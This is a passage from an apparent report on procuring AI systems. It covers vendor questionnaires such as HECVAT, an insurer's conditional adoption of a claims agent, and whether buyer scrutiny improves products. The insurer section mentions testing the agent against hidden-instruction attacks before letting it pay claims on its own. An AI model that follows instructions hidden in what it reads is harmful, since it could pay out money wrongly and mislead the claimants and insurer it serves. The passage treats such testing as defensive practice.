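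Total scores also depend on how many questions a form asks about each subject. If all 321 HECVAT questions counted equally, a vendor could fail all 32 about AI and still score 90%.

Changing how the questions are weighted changes a vendor's total score, even if its answers stay the same. Craciun's *Vendor Assessment (HECVAT)* gives three scores for the classroom software Socrative: 89% overall, 92% on the most important questions and 83% on privacy. The HECVAT workbook calculates all three from the company's own responses. A university that mainly worries about students' records would want to know which privacy questions the company lost points on.

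EDUCAUSE's *HECVAT 4* (2025) describes the form as a way to compare vendors with an institution's own policies and risk tolerance. A total score published by the vendor can't reflect these. The form lets buyers change the weights and mark some requirements as non-negotiable. Setting a minimum for each important row is better than any weighting, because it prevents a good answer about encryption from compensating for a bad one about fraud.

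### A conditional decision

The grid didn't support a plain yes or no. On 1 December, the insurer decided to buy the agent on these conditions:

- From January 2027, the agent drafts recommendations on English claims, and a handler approves every payment and refusal.
- Staff handle Spanish claims until the agent does at least as well as they do on 300 new ones.
- The agent may pay up to $500 by itself once it has resisted 300 new hidden-instruction attacks without a failure, which would make a failure rate above 1% unlikely. The daily cap of $20,000 then applies.
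- The contract requires notice of changes and incidents, and lets the insurer leave if the agent fails a retest.
- The head of claims can switch the agent off, and the insurer keeps enough trained staff to get through a storm without it.

Each condition has an owner and a test for when it can be lifted. The insurer also plants known errors among the agent's recommendations to check that handlers still read them.

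It will go through the whole grid again in June 2027 and every six months after that. It will revisit the rows on accuracy and hidden instructions sooner if the model version changes, and the row on data if the cloud host changes. It would also ask questions after an incident, a new type of claim, a new tool or a rewritten safety policy.

The insurer may also need these records for its regulator. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which represents US state insurance regulators, is testing a tool for examining how insurers use and govern AI. NAIC's *AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot* (2026) lists Pennsylvania among the participating states. According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* (2026), regulators are moving AI governance "from the policy manual into the examination file". Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine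 Learning* reports that regulators have since broadened the pilot.

### How much effort a purchase deserves

The insurer's procedure took about three months, which would be far too long for a tool that summarises staff meetings. How thorough a buyer should be depends on what the system can do on its own, how much harm one mistake could cause, how many people it could affect before anyone noticed, and whether the buyer could undo the damage.

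For the meeting tool, it would be enough to spend an hour reading the public documents and email the vendor to ask where the recordings go, whether the vendor trains on them, and how to delete them. The trial could be one meeting whose participants check the summary.

A chatbot that answers customers' questions but can't change their accounts needs the full written set, a short call and a trial with a few hundred real questions. A system that moves money, affects someone's health or decides whether a person gets a job or a home needs all eight steps and should start with limited powers.

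A buyer with little time should shorten the questionnaire before dropping the trial, because fifty well-chosen cases can reveal a serious weakness that 300 written answers leave out. The buyer should also reconsider how deeply it reviews the product whenever the use changes. If the insurer later lets the agent refuse claims, its first grid will contain very little information about that use.

### Whether buyers' questions make products safer

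Questions can clearly help a buyer protect itself. A stronger claim is that questions also make vendors' products safer, because vendors that want sales will fix what customers ask about. For this to work, buyers have to ask, judge the answers and act on them, and vendors have to notice and improve the product.

Some buyers do question their vendors. The University of Massachusetts system requires a completed HECVAT questionnaire from every supplier with AI or machine-learning products, and SaltyCloud counts more than 250 institutions that use the form. But SaltyCloud reports that 63% of institutions have no formal process for managing supplier risk, and most organisations in Compliance Week's survey didn't track their third parties' AI at all.

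Judging the answers is harder. EDUCAUSE's *Using AI to Analyze and Evaluate the HECVAT* (2026), a webinar announcement, says reviewing a completed form can take significant time and expertise. Kuehnert and colleagues found that the GovAI Coalition's reviewers mainly check whether vendors have completed the AI FactSheet, not whether the answers are accurate or technically sound. Even in British finance, few firms said they understood their suppliers' AI systems in depth.

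Not every buyer has to be an expert, though, because when a vendor sells everyone the same product, a fix made for one demanding customer also protects the others. For instance, if the insurer's vendor adds hidden-instruction tests to its release process, all its customers benefit. This works less well when the vendor can limit the extra safeguard to the customer that asked for it.

Buyers also have to be willing to reject a product or restrict its use. Ontario, for example, approved AI scribes that had recorded the wrong drug. Vendors must complete the GovAI Coalition's form to join, so leaving it blank can keep them out, but vague answers may have no consequences. Customers do sometimes leave a vendor. Three AI companies left the audit-preparation start-up Delve after the allegations against it, though they were responding to a public scandal rather than a weak answer.

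Some evidence suggests that vendors notice. Most of the vendors Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed supported more rigorous evaluation, often because it would set their products apart. One said that sharing more with state and local governments had led to better opportunities. This shows that openness can be rewarded, but the reward might improve vendors' forms without improving their products. Honest audits led Gujarat's factories to pollute less, but those factories faced a regulator, while most AI buyers can only spend their money elsewhere.

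The argument gets weaker with each step. Suppose 40% of buyers ask, half of those can judge the answers, half of those act on them, and the vendor improves its product in half of those cases. These percentages are illustrative, but together they give:

0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05, or 5% of purchases

For a vendor with 200 customers, that is ten purchases. Ten small clinics might not change its plans, while one large hospital group could.

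Critics also worry that questions encourage box-ticking. A vendor can hire someone to write convincing answers. The more standard the question, the easier it is to prepare an answer that reveals nothing. Asking for failure counts helps, and so does running a trial, because good writing won't improve the trial's results.

The time vendors spend answering questions is also a serious objection. If 200 customers each sent a vendor 300 questions a year, and each answer took five minutes, the vendor would spend 5,000 hours on forms, which is the work of nearly three full-time employees who could have been testing the product. Small vendors would suffer most, and buyers might favour large companies that have a department for questionnaires.

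Standard forms reduce this work because a vendor can reuse its answers. ITFA's *FCCI Technology Operationalisation Guidelines* (2025), from a trade-finance association, urges financial institutions to standardise their requirements for managing model risk, and vendors to prepare standard documents in return. But a shared form saves more time for the vendor than for its customers. If 250 universities receive the same HECVAT, each may still have to review it.

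Sharing the reviews would save much more. Kuehnert and colleagues suggest that the GovAI Coalition help governments exchange their experiences as customers. In the insurance case, six insurers could each pay $5,000 toward a $30,000 hidden-instruction test, then run separate trials on their own claims. They could also afford a better tester than any of them would hire alone.

Shared reviews go out of date, however, and a mistake in one can mislead every buyer that relies on it. HECVAT's central index of completed forms closed in July 2025, and SaltyCloud says exchanging forms directly avoids stale assessments. A shared review should therefore name the exact version tested and expire when that version changes. Competing companies should take legal advice and decide separately what to buy, because agreeing not to buy from a vendor could break competition law.

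Acting together also gives buyers more bargaining power. One insurer may matter little to a software firm, and the firm may matter even less to the developer of its model. A group that provides a third of the firm's revenue could probably get a Spanish test that a single customer could not. The group would have much less influence over how the developer trains its next model. For risks in the model itself, buyers depend mainly on regulators, outside evaluators and the developer's largest customers.
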